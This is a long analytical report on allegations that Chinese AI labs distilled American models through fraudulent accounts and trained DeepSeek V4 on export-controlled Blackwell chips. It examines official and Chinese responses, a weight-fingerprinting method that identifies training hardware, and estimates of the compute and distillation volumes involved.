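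Smuggling is compatible with the case for selling Nvidia's chips to China, and in one respect supports it. If Chinese buyers will pay smugglers and risk losing their supply to get Nvidia's chips, they must prefer them to Huawei's, and Nvidia would probably win customers from Huawei in an open market. But smuggling weakens Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs. Leland Miller, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Axios (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026) that people would not go to such lengths without "enormous desperation" for advanced chips among Chinese technology companies.

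Sacks was readier to believe the accusation that DeepSeek distilled American models. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). He saw no conflict between accepting that and favouring chip sales, and there need not be one, because a person can think that DeepSeek copied from American models and still prefer that it use American chips.

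### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials answered in general terms. On 23 February, the Chinese embassy accused Washington of "politicizing economic, trade, and technological issues". In a memo two months later, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the memo's allegations "groundless" and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Neither the embassy nor Guo is reported to have mentioned accounts, proxy services or chips in Inner Mongolia.

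*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), published in May by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a fuller reply. It argues that distillation is an ordinary technique which Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 2015, that Washington is turning a technical matter into one of theft and security, and that Chinese progress has other causes. It makes little attempt to show that the labs didn't distil Claude. It attributes the campaign to money, arguing that American companies spend billions of dollars training a leading model and that this investment becomes a burden if a competitor can get similar capabilities cheaply through distillation.

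The claim that distillation is ordinary is well supported. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), teaching material for people who train AI agents, describes distillation as widely used in the later training stages of that year's leading models. But the material covers labs that distil their own models, which Anthropic never objected to. A technique can be common without a lab being entitled to use it on anyone's model by any means.

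The Fudan essay also credits DeepSeek with designing its own architecture, the structure of the network whose weights are adjusted during training. It cites multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the record a model keeps of the text it has processed, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, with which a model looks back at only the most relevant parts of a long text. It also cites mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the network work on any given word. Mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, but DeepSeek developed its own version.

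DeepSeek could not have got any of these from Claude, because Claude's replies are text, which doesn't reveal the structure of the network that produced it. So the essay is right that distillation cannot explain DeepSeek's efficiency. But Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting reasoning and grades, which are training data, and a lab can design an excellent network and still train it on answers from another lab's model.

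The essay is less consistent about how much those answers matter. It says that Americans overestimate the role of distillation, and that the breakthroughs came from high-quality domestic data and better algorithms. Yet its explanation of the American companies' motives assumes that distillation can cheaply reproduce what they spent billions on. It also says that American measures may, in the short term, raise the cost of late-stage training and leave a gap in the supply of "high-quality synthetic data" (training material that models write). If cutting off American models would leave such a gap, some labs must be getting a useful amount of data from them.

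The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, returned to the subject in June, after Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, relied on Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", meaning that Anthropic wanted to deny others a method it had used itself. He also said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources. That claim comes closer to a denial than anything the officials said, but the article offers no evidence for it and doesn't discuss what Anthropic said about the accounts.

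None of these replies comes from the three accused labs. The closest to an inside view is from Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited all three labs in the months after Anthropic's post. Xu assumes that they distil, and thinks they do it because they are short of good data. American labs can buy data from an industry of companies that pay software engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. China has no such industry, and one research team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. That contradicts the Fudan essay's remark about high-quality domestic data.

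### Testing the double-standard charge

The Fudan essay's oldest examples of American distillation are Alpaca, from Stanford, and Vicuna, from the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers made both by training an existing model on text from OpenAI's GPT models or conversations with them. They did it openly, and nobody called it theft. The examples show that American researchers regarded the technique as normal, but because both were university projects that posed no commercial threat to OpenAI, they don't show how an American company would have treated a rival.

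Its most recent example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company behind the tool Cursor launched in March 2026. The company advertised the model as its own until developers noticed an internal label containing the name Kimi. A co-founder then admitted that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, one of the three labs that Anthropic had accused a month earlier. A colleague added that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base.

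Cursor took Kimi's published weights and trained them further, which is not distillation, though the essay presents it as an American company distilling a Chinese model. Moonshot had released those weights for others to build on, so Cursor did not have to deceive it to get the model. Anthropic, by contrast, bars Chinese companies from Claude altogether and says the labs got in with false accounts. Cursor can fairly be criticised for keeping quiet about where its model came from, and it may have owed Moonshot a credit under the licence.

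The essay leaves out better examples. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic*, his May 2026 post on Interconnects, that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are "in large part distilled from Chinese, open-weight models". That is distillation in the proper sense, though again from models their makers had given away. Elon Musk's company xAI is a more awkward example for the American side. In the court case between Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said that AI companies generally distil one another, and answered "Partly" when the lawyer asked if that meant yes.

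OpenAI's models are closed, and its terms generally forbid using them to build competing ones. So an American company seems to have done to another American company much of what DeepSeek is accused of. Yet the official who spoke to Reuters named xAI only as one of DeepSeek's victims. The double-standard charge has real force here, but it lacks an American counterpart to the thousands of fraudulent accounts, since nothing in Musk's answer suggests that xAI hid who it was. Anthropic's own rules explain part of that difference, because they let American labs but not Chinese ones open accounts under their own names. But Anthropic is free to choose its customers, as Xu also says, and being refused service doesn't entitle a company to get it by fraud.

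The last part of the charge concerns Anthropic's record with books. Authors sued the company for downloading about seven million pirated books to train its models. Lichtenberg reported that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. When Anthropic published its accusations, Musk joked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

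The charge of hypocrisy is justified, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek used false accounts. The lawsuit suggests a fair way to think about both cases. According to the Fudan essay, the court held that training on lawfully acquired books might count as fair use, but let the claims about acquiring and storing pirated copies go forward, so Anthropic's trouble came from how it got the books. By the same distinction, training on Claude's answers might be acceptable, but using false accounts would still be wrong. This judgment is harsher on DeepSeek than the Chinese replies are, but milder than Anthropic's talk of attacks.

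### Lambert's objection to the phrase "distillation attack"

Lambert makes much the same distinction from the technical side. In May he wrote that some Chinese labs are abusing American companies' services, and that stopping them matters for the American lead. But he would call what they do jailbreaking or abuse. He thinks "distillation attack" is "a horrible term" because it ties a technique nearly everyone uses to the fraud a few labs committed to use it.

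Lambert had explained in February, in the first of his Interconnects posts on the subject, that people use the word "distillation" loosely. In the 2015 sense, a student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Nobody can do that with Claude through its ordinary interface, which returns the chosen words without their probabilities. Labs now use the term mostly for the use of synthetic data, which Lambert considers perhaps the most useful tool a researcher has for improving models from day to day.

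It is also hard to say what counts as distillation, as an example in Lambert's May post shows. A researcher uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of examples, and trains a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text. The small model then converts a huge number of documents, and the researcher trains a new model from scratch on that text. Lambert asks whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT. Any law against distillation would have to settle this, but a broad definition would cover ordinary data processing, and a narrow one would be easy to get around by adding a step.

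American companies had mostly tolerated all this. Their terms forbade using a model to build a competitor, and academics and open-model builders worried a lot about that rule in 2022 and 2023. By late 2024 they worried less, because the companies had rarely enforced it. Lambert knew of one prominent case, before the Chinese ones, in which a company restricted corporate accounts.

Lambert now fears a hasty response from Washington, where a bill, an executive order and inquiries into American users of Chinese models were all under way by May. He expects rules vague or burdensome enough to deter small developers, or penalties for anyone who builds on a Chinese model whose maker once abused Claude. He doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. Academics and small companies depend heavily on the Chinese models, and building an American replacement that people adopted would take more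 than six months. The Chinese labs would probably carry on regardless. Lambert has a stake in this, since he helps build the Olmo models at Ai2, an American research institute, and trains them partly on other models' outputs.

Anthropic could reply that its post distinguished legitimate distillation from illicit distillation, and the White House memo made a similar exception. Lambert grants that Anthropic worded this cleverly, but complains that it didn't say how much the illicit kind involves hacking or false identities. He also doubts that people will keep making such distinctions in public debate. For example, "open source" and "open weight" once meant different things, but most people now say "open" for both.

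But Lambert's own terms, jailbreaking and account fraud, leave out the purpose. Anthropic objects to this case because the labs were training competitors, and it would presumably have objected even if DeepSeek had bought the same answers under its real name. "Unauthorised distillation" would keep Lambert's distinction because it covers both the training and the lack of permission.

### Whether dependence would keep Chinese labs behind

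Lambert ends his May post with an idea from Xu that closely resembles the Sacks and Huang case for selling chips. If Chinese labs rely on American models for data, they may never learn to produce it themselves or take the lead. Cutting them off would slow them at first but eventually make them stronger. Lambert notes that Americans are having the same debate about chips.

Lambert thinks the parallel is limited because chips are physical goods. In February he thought that restricting their sale would be far more effective than trying to stop distillation, which seemed to him almost impossible to prevent entirely. So on the question that matters most for export controls, he is closer to Anthropic than to Huang. He also doubts that a student model must stay weaker than its teacher. Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes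 much of that to good distillation from Opus.

Another reason Xu expects little from a crackdown is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Xiaomi can train models on data from their own apps and devices, so they need Claude less than independent companies like DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do. As evidence, he noted that Anthropic had accused none of the big companies. Anthropic later accused Alibaba. If that accusation is true, it weakens his evidence, because a lab with plenty of its own data still found Claude's answers worth taking.

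## Whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips

The official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Blackwells and that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, which implied that somebody had smuggled them there. In February 2026 the public had only anonymous sources for any of this. Good technical evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells appeared in November, but the claims about location and smuggling still rest on anonymous sources.

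### The reports before V4's release

The Information's December 2025 story cited six unnamed people and described the chips' route. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries that permitted their sale, inspected there by companies that develop server equipment, then taken apart and shipped to China. The Information did not name the countries.

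DeepSeek did not respond. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched". This is a weak rebuttal, because Nvidia would have seen nothing wrong if smugglers waited until an inspection was over before dismantling the servers. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case also make the scheme look less far-fetched.

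The official's statement two months later matched The Information's report that DeepSeek had Blackwells inside China, and added their probable location. It's hard to say how much this agreement strengthens the claim, because both accounts could have come from the same intelligence. The official would not say how the government knew, and some of The Information's sources may have been officials or people who had spoken to officials.

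### What DeepSeek disclosed about its hardware

DeepSeek had been open about the chips behind its earlier model V3, released in December 2024, saying it had used 2,048 H800s. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told a House committee that V3's paper gave a total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Spread over 2,048 chips, that comes to about 57 days.

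V4's technical report does not name the chips DeepSeek used for training, though it gives many other details, including the amount of training text. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) puts that amount at 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3.

Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* audited the 4,000 most downloaded models with public weights and found that few developers disclose their hardware. But DeepSeek had disclosed its hardware before, and a company that had trained on smuggled chips would have an obvious reason to stop. So might one that had rented Blackwells abroad, since members of Congress wanted to end such rentals, or one that didn't want to advertise its use of Nvidia chips while Beijing was promoting Huawei. The omission is therefore only slight evidence for the official's claim.

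The Huawei support that accompanied V4's release doesn't count against the claim that DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells, because engineers can adapt the published weights to any capable chip. TechInsights (2026) described V4 as "running on domestic Huawei chips that weren't supposed to work", but that concerns running the finished model, not training it. NVIDIA also published a guide to running V4 on Blackwells.

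### How a chip leaves a mark on a model's weights

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its author is Will DePue, and TechCrunch describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit that he leads. DePue used to be a researcher at OpenAI, which has its own complaints against DeepSeek. But he worked entirely from weights that the Chinese labs had published, and he released code and samples so that others could check the results.

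His method depends on the starting values of a model's weights, which labs set just before training. Labs use random-looking values, because weights that all started out the same would tend to learn the same thing. A program called a pseudorandom number generator computes them from a single number, the seed. The same seed with the same settings always gives the same values, which lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly.

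A large model has billions of weights, so a chip divides the work of filling them in among many threads, which are small streams of calculation that run side by side. Each thread produces its own sequence of numbers and puts them at regular intervals in the array of weights. Suppose that one chip has three threads and another has four. Thread A produces the numbers A1, A2, A3 and so on, thread B produces B1, B2, B3, and the chips fill the first eight places like this:

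| Place in the array | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

With the same seed, thread A produces the same numbers on both chips, but the arrangement of the numbers differs from the fourth place on. Someone who knows the seed can therefore work out the number of threads from the arrangement.

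The number of threads in turn depends on the chip. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch, the software DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads per processor core (which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor) when it fills a large enough array. The H100, H200 and H800 have 132 cores in the versions DePue considered and use 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 and use 311,296. Chips with the same number of cores leave the same fingerprint, so the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H200, or a B200 from a B300.

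Training then changes some weights much more than others. A model's vocabulary includes some reserved tokens that never occur in the training text, and the weights for these tokens keep their starting values almost exactly. Most other weights change a good deal but still have what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values.

Even a weak correlation between trained weights and their starting values can be detected if there are many weights to compare. If a million trained weights are compared with the starting values that a wrong guess at the seed and thread count would have produced, the correlation should be close to zero. Chance will typically move it by about 0.001 (one divided by the square root of a million), a deviation statisticians call one sigma. A correlation of 0.05 would be too faint to see on a graph, but it would be 50 sigma from zero.

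DePue did not know the seeds, so he tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, and for each model picked the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. With that many combinations, some will fit by luck, so he then tested the chosen one on weights he had kept out of the search, where a lucky fit shouldn't hold up.

### What DePue found in V4

The two V4 models match two different kinds of Blackwell, while V3 matches the Hoppers that DeepSeek said it had used.

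| Model | Released | Processor cores | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper (DeepSeek disclosed H800s) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

DePue also found Blackwell fingerprints in four models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. But the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on another kind of specialised AI chip.

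The matches are too strong to be accidental. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best accidental match among six trillion combinations would reach about 8 sigma. That estimate is, if anything, slightly high, since chance produces a 7.3-sigma result about once in seven trillion tries. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test that DePue reports reached 20 sigma.

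A high sigma does not rule out a systematic mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how PyTorch arranges the numbers. DePue therefore tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. This is weaker evidence if most of the models were older, because a method that always answered "Hopper" would also do well on those. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is a more useful test. Nvidia's technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of its training, and DePue's method correctly gives 152 cores.

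DePue also tried to recreate the starting values on real chips, which is his most convincing test. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*. Running ordinary PyTorch on a B300, DePue reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched to the last bit. He could not reproduce them on an H100. In a similar test for Moonshot's Kimi K3, he recovered all 13 surviving rows on a GB200. He reported no such test for V4-Pro, but K3 has the same 152-core layout, so the K3 test at least confirms that a GB200 produces that layout.

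The only alternative to Blackwell that DePue identified was AMD's MI300X chip, which arranges the numbers in the same way when configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. To distinguish between the two, DePue used small differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips carry out one of the calculations. Owen reports that the two makers' chips would give different results for 377 values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

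The same test was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. DePue considers AMD chips very unlikely for these models too, because a lab would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. They are even less likely for V4-Pro, because the V4-Flash result shows that DeepSeek used Blackwells for a model it released at the same time. Using AMD chips would not clear DeepSeek of evading export controls, because the United States also restricts exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

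Nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings when Antipov wrote on 16 November. But a mistake about V4-Flash should be fairly easy to find, because the weights come from DeepSeek and anyone with access to a B300 can run DePue's code and compare the numbers.

The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of American chips. If the official meant this kind of trace, DeepSeek did not remove it. The official may have meant something else, such as a line in the model's documentation or code.

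### Whether the chips that started V4 also trained it

A hardware fingerprint shows which chips generated a model's starting values, which are set before the months of training begin. DePue writes that his findings support the inference that the training ran on Blackwells but don't prove it. Some coverage dropped this distinction. TechCrunch wrote that the labs had trained the models on the restricted chips. Tom's Hardware wrote the same in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* and called the evidence strong.

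Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which came out six weeks before K3, shows why the distinction matters. Most of its weights date from the company's Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot seems to have taken an older model and added a new piece on newer chips. Most of the weights would still match Hopper chips even if Moonshot had done all the later training on Blackwells. DeepSeek could in principle have done the reverse, starting V4 on Blackwells and training it on something else.

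That would be odd, though. A training program normally generates the starting values itself, on the machines that will do the training. Generating them takes very little computing power and training takes an enormous amount, so a lab with many Blackwells would want to use them for training. A lab with only a few Blackwells for testing might set up its model on those and then move to a big Hopper cluster. DeepSeek could have done this, but it would have had to do it twice, on two kinds of Blackwell, and The Information had reported several thousand chips.

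So DeepSeek probably trained V4 on Blackwells, at least in large part. The fingerprint can't show what share of the training ran on them, or which chips DeepSeek used for later stages such as reinforcement learning. The official's comments to Reuters didn't specify this either.

### How many chips V4-Pro would have needed

DePue estimated the size of the cluster from the size of the model and the amount of text DeepSeek trained it on. The usual approximation is:

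training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process a given token. The six is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. About two are needed to process the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weight during training. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to NVIDIA. With 33 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

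Nvidia rates each Blackwell chip in the GB200 at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second using 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so DePue assumed that they achieve 35% of their rated speed, or about 8.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need around 128,000 days, so DeepSeek would need about 2,100 chips to finish in 60 days or about 1,400 to finish in 90.

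Unemployment Labs' best estimate was 2,000 to 2,500 chips for a run of two to three months, which on these figures fits a run of about two months. Its full range was 750 to 6,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the length of the run and the number format. If DeepSeek used eight-bit numbers and still got 35% of the chips' rated speed, it would need half as many chips, because Blackwells work twice as fast in that format.

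DePue's arithmetic can be checked against V3, because DeepSeek disclosed the hardware it used. The arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek used 2,048. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2,788,000 GPU-hours, that means each H800 ran at about a third of its rated 16-bit speed, close to the assumed 35%.

DePue seems to have raised his estimates within days. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, published on 13 November, gives 500 to 3,000 chips per training run, as the first version of the study did. A day later, Khải Minh's *DeepSeek và Moonshot bị nghi dùng tới 4.500 GPU Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reported up to 4,500 chips. Antipov attributes that number to Kimi K3 and gives about 3,000 for V4-Pro. He adds that DePue considers the estimates unreliable.

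At $70,000 a chip, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million, and 3,000 would cost $210 million. DePue based the $70,000 price on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. Smugglers would presumably charge more. If DeepSeek rented the chips for a few months, it would have paid far less.

According to the study's first version, V4-Flash would have needed another 1,000 to 1,500 chips. If DeepSeek trained each model entirely on the kind of chip it started with, the two models can't have shared chips and would have needed 3,000 to 4,000 in total. That is consistent with The Information's "several thousand", but only weakly supports it, because the wider ranges for the two models add up to anywhere from 1,000 to 10,500.

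### Where the chips were

The fingerprint cannot show where the chips were, because a B300 in Malaysia and a B300 in Inner Mongolia generate identical numbers from the same seed. DePue states that his findings "do not establish where the chips were located". The evidence that they were in China has not changed since February and consists of accounts from The Information's sources and a statement by an official who said "likely".

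DeepSeek may instead have rented Blackwell chips abroad, as other Chinese companies do, often lawfully. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to TechCrunch figures that Owen cites.

Moonshot's case suggests that a lab may be able to both acquire Blackwell servers and use Blackwell chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in the summer that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand (Tom's Hardware, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Servers of this type usually hold eight chips,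 so the deal would have covered about 256, far fewer than DePue thinks Kimi K3 needed.

DeepSeek might also have used some chips in China and others abroad. The two fingerprints make this a little more plausible, because they suggest two sets of hardware, whereas the official mentioned one cluster. Or DeepSeek might have rented Blackwells in China from another company, in which case the official was right about the country but perhaps wrong that the chips were in DeepSeek's own data centre.

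The type of chip is weak evidence that V4-Pro was trained in a data centre abroad rather than on smuggled chips. Nvidia sells the GB200 largely in racks that link 72 chips, the systems that Huang said weigh nearly two tons. Taking such a rack apart, shipping it and getting it working again is harder than doing the same with an eight-chip server, but people who could smuggle thousands of chips might well manage it.

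### Whether anyone smuggled the chips

If the Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly smuggled them into China. Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported an American licence to export them there. DeepSeek may not have been the smuggler, since it could have bought or rented the chips from a middleman after they arrived. If the chips were in Malaysia or Thailand, there may have been no smuggling.

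The Information's account of dismantled servers is the only detailed public description of how DeepSeek's chips might have got into China. DePue's study can't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented, because both leave the same fingerprint.

The study makes the anonymous sources somewhat more credible. Eleven months before DePue published, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using Blackwells, and the official said so almost nine months before. Both seem to have been right about something outsiders could not check at the time. But a source could easily know that DeepSeek was using Blackwells and be wrong about where they were, especially if the company was using chips in more than one country.

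## How much American models' outputs helped DeepSeek

Anthropic and the unnamed official both said that DeepSeek had drawn on American models. DeepSeek could have collected those models' outputs without gaining much from them. By the end of 2026, there was a good deal of evidence that it had collected outputs, but very little about how much they had improved its models.

### What OpenAI, the US agencies and Anthropic say DeepSeek took

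In early 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data without authorisation. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to the House Select Committee on China. It also released the memo publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs as it trained the successor to R1, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times.

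OpenAI wrote that it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its restrictions through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI linked the activity to DeepSeek's own staff, as Anthropic did eleven days later. But Bloomberg's report doesn't give the number of accounts or exchanges, so readers can't judge the scale from it. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

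On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models. They listed twelve American models that it had distilled, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and nine kinds of capability, from legal work and creative writing to the skills of AI agents.

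The dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models on the list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list came out. The oldest, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that September. GPT-5, also on the list, came out in August. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. That would resolve most of the conflict, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after mid-2025. Only the older GPT models on the list could have helped DeepSeek build the original R1. The agencies' section on DeepSeek doesn't mention V4.

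In that section the agencies don't explain how they know what DeepSeek did or say how much it extracted. They give only a combined figure for the six companies, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". Some of the advisory seems to come from Anthropic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes passages on MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and on DeepSeek prompting models to write out their reasoning, and both details were in Anthropic's February post. The agencies can't have got their claims about Gemini and Grok from that post, so they also had other sources, either their own intelligence or other companies.

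The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence. Even if the government knew about the campaigns, that would not mean it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

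Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) two days after the advisory. It covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic now attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the table divides each total by the number of days.

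| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

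In February, DeepSeek was a very small user of Claude compared with Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, by Anthropic's count, it averaged nearly six times as many exchanges a day as the entire February total of 150,000. The fortnight may have been unusually busy, so its daily average is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

The figures for Alibaba suggest that Anthropic's early counts can be too low. In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the operators targeted software engineering and agent skills. By September, Anthropic's count was 151 million for May to July. Either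 Alibaba's use rose sharply in July or Anthropic had found traffic that it missed the first time. It could also have missed some of DeepSeek's early traffic.

The September report also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing their own customers' data. The headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) describes the charge as leaking Chinese users' data to Claude for distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the American government's claims about distillation as "groundless and legally unsound".

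DeepSeek has made only a narrow denial. According to The Slop's *Washington warns every government Chinese AI theft*, it has described V3's data as "naturally occurring" material from the web and denied deliberately training on text generated by OpenAI's models. That doesn't rule out accidental training on ChatGPT's answers, which are common on the web, and it doesn't cover V4 or Claude.

DeepSeek very probably collected American models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic could each see their own traffic, and both traced some of it to people at DeepSeek. Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and neither has let outsiders check the underlying records, but both could be wrong only if they had made the same mistake separately or invented the same story.

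### The volume compared with V4's training data

Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers measure training text in tokens, so any comparison needs a guess about the length of an exchange. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens when he estimated Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals in February. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 0.9% of the February total, and at the lower figure they come to:

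150,000 exchanges × 10,000 tokens = 1.5 billion tokens

V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, so the exchanges would equal about 0.0045% of it, or one token in 22,000. At 25,000 tokens an exchange, the share rises to about 0.011%. If Anthropic had also missed nine tenths of the traffic, the share would still be only about 0.1%. The true figure could easily be lower, because an exchange in which Claude only graded an answer might produce very few tokens.

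But nearly all of those 33 trillion tokens would have gone into the long first stage of training. Claude's answers are more useful in supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model practises on prompts paired with good responses. The value of the exchanges is therefore better judged against the size of a fine-tuning set, which is far smaller. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. In August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he put the usual size of such sets at around a million prompts.

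The table sets both of Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek against these yardsticks, at 10,000 tokens an exchange.

| Yardstick | Exchanges in the February post (1.5 billion tokens) | Exchanges in July (121 billion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro's training text, 33 trillion tokens | 0.0045% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning set ten times Olmo 3's, 200 billion tokens | 0.75% | 60% |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, 20 billion tokens | 7.5% | six times as large |
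| Typical fine-tuning set, about a million prompts | 15% | twelve times as large |

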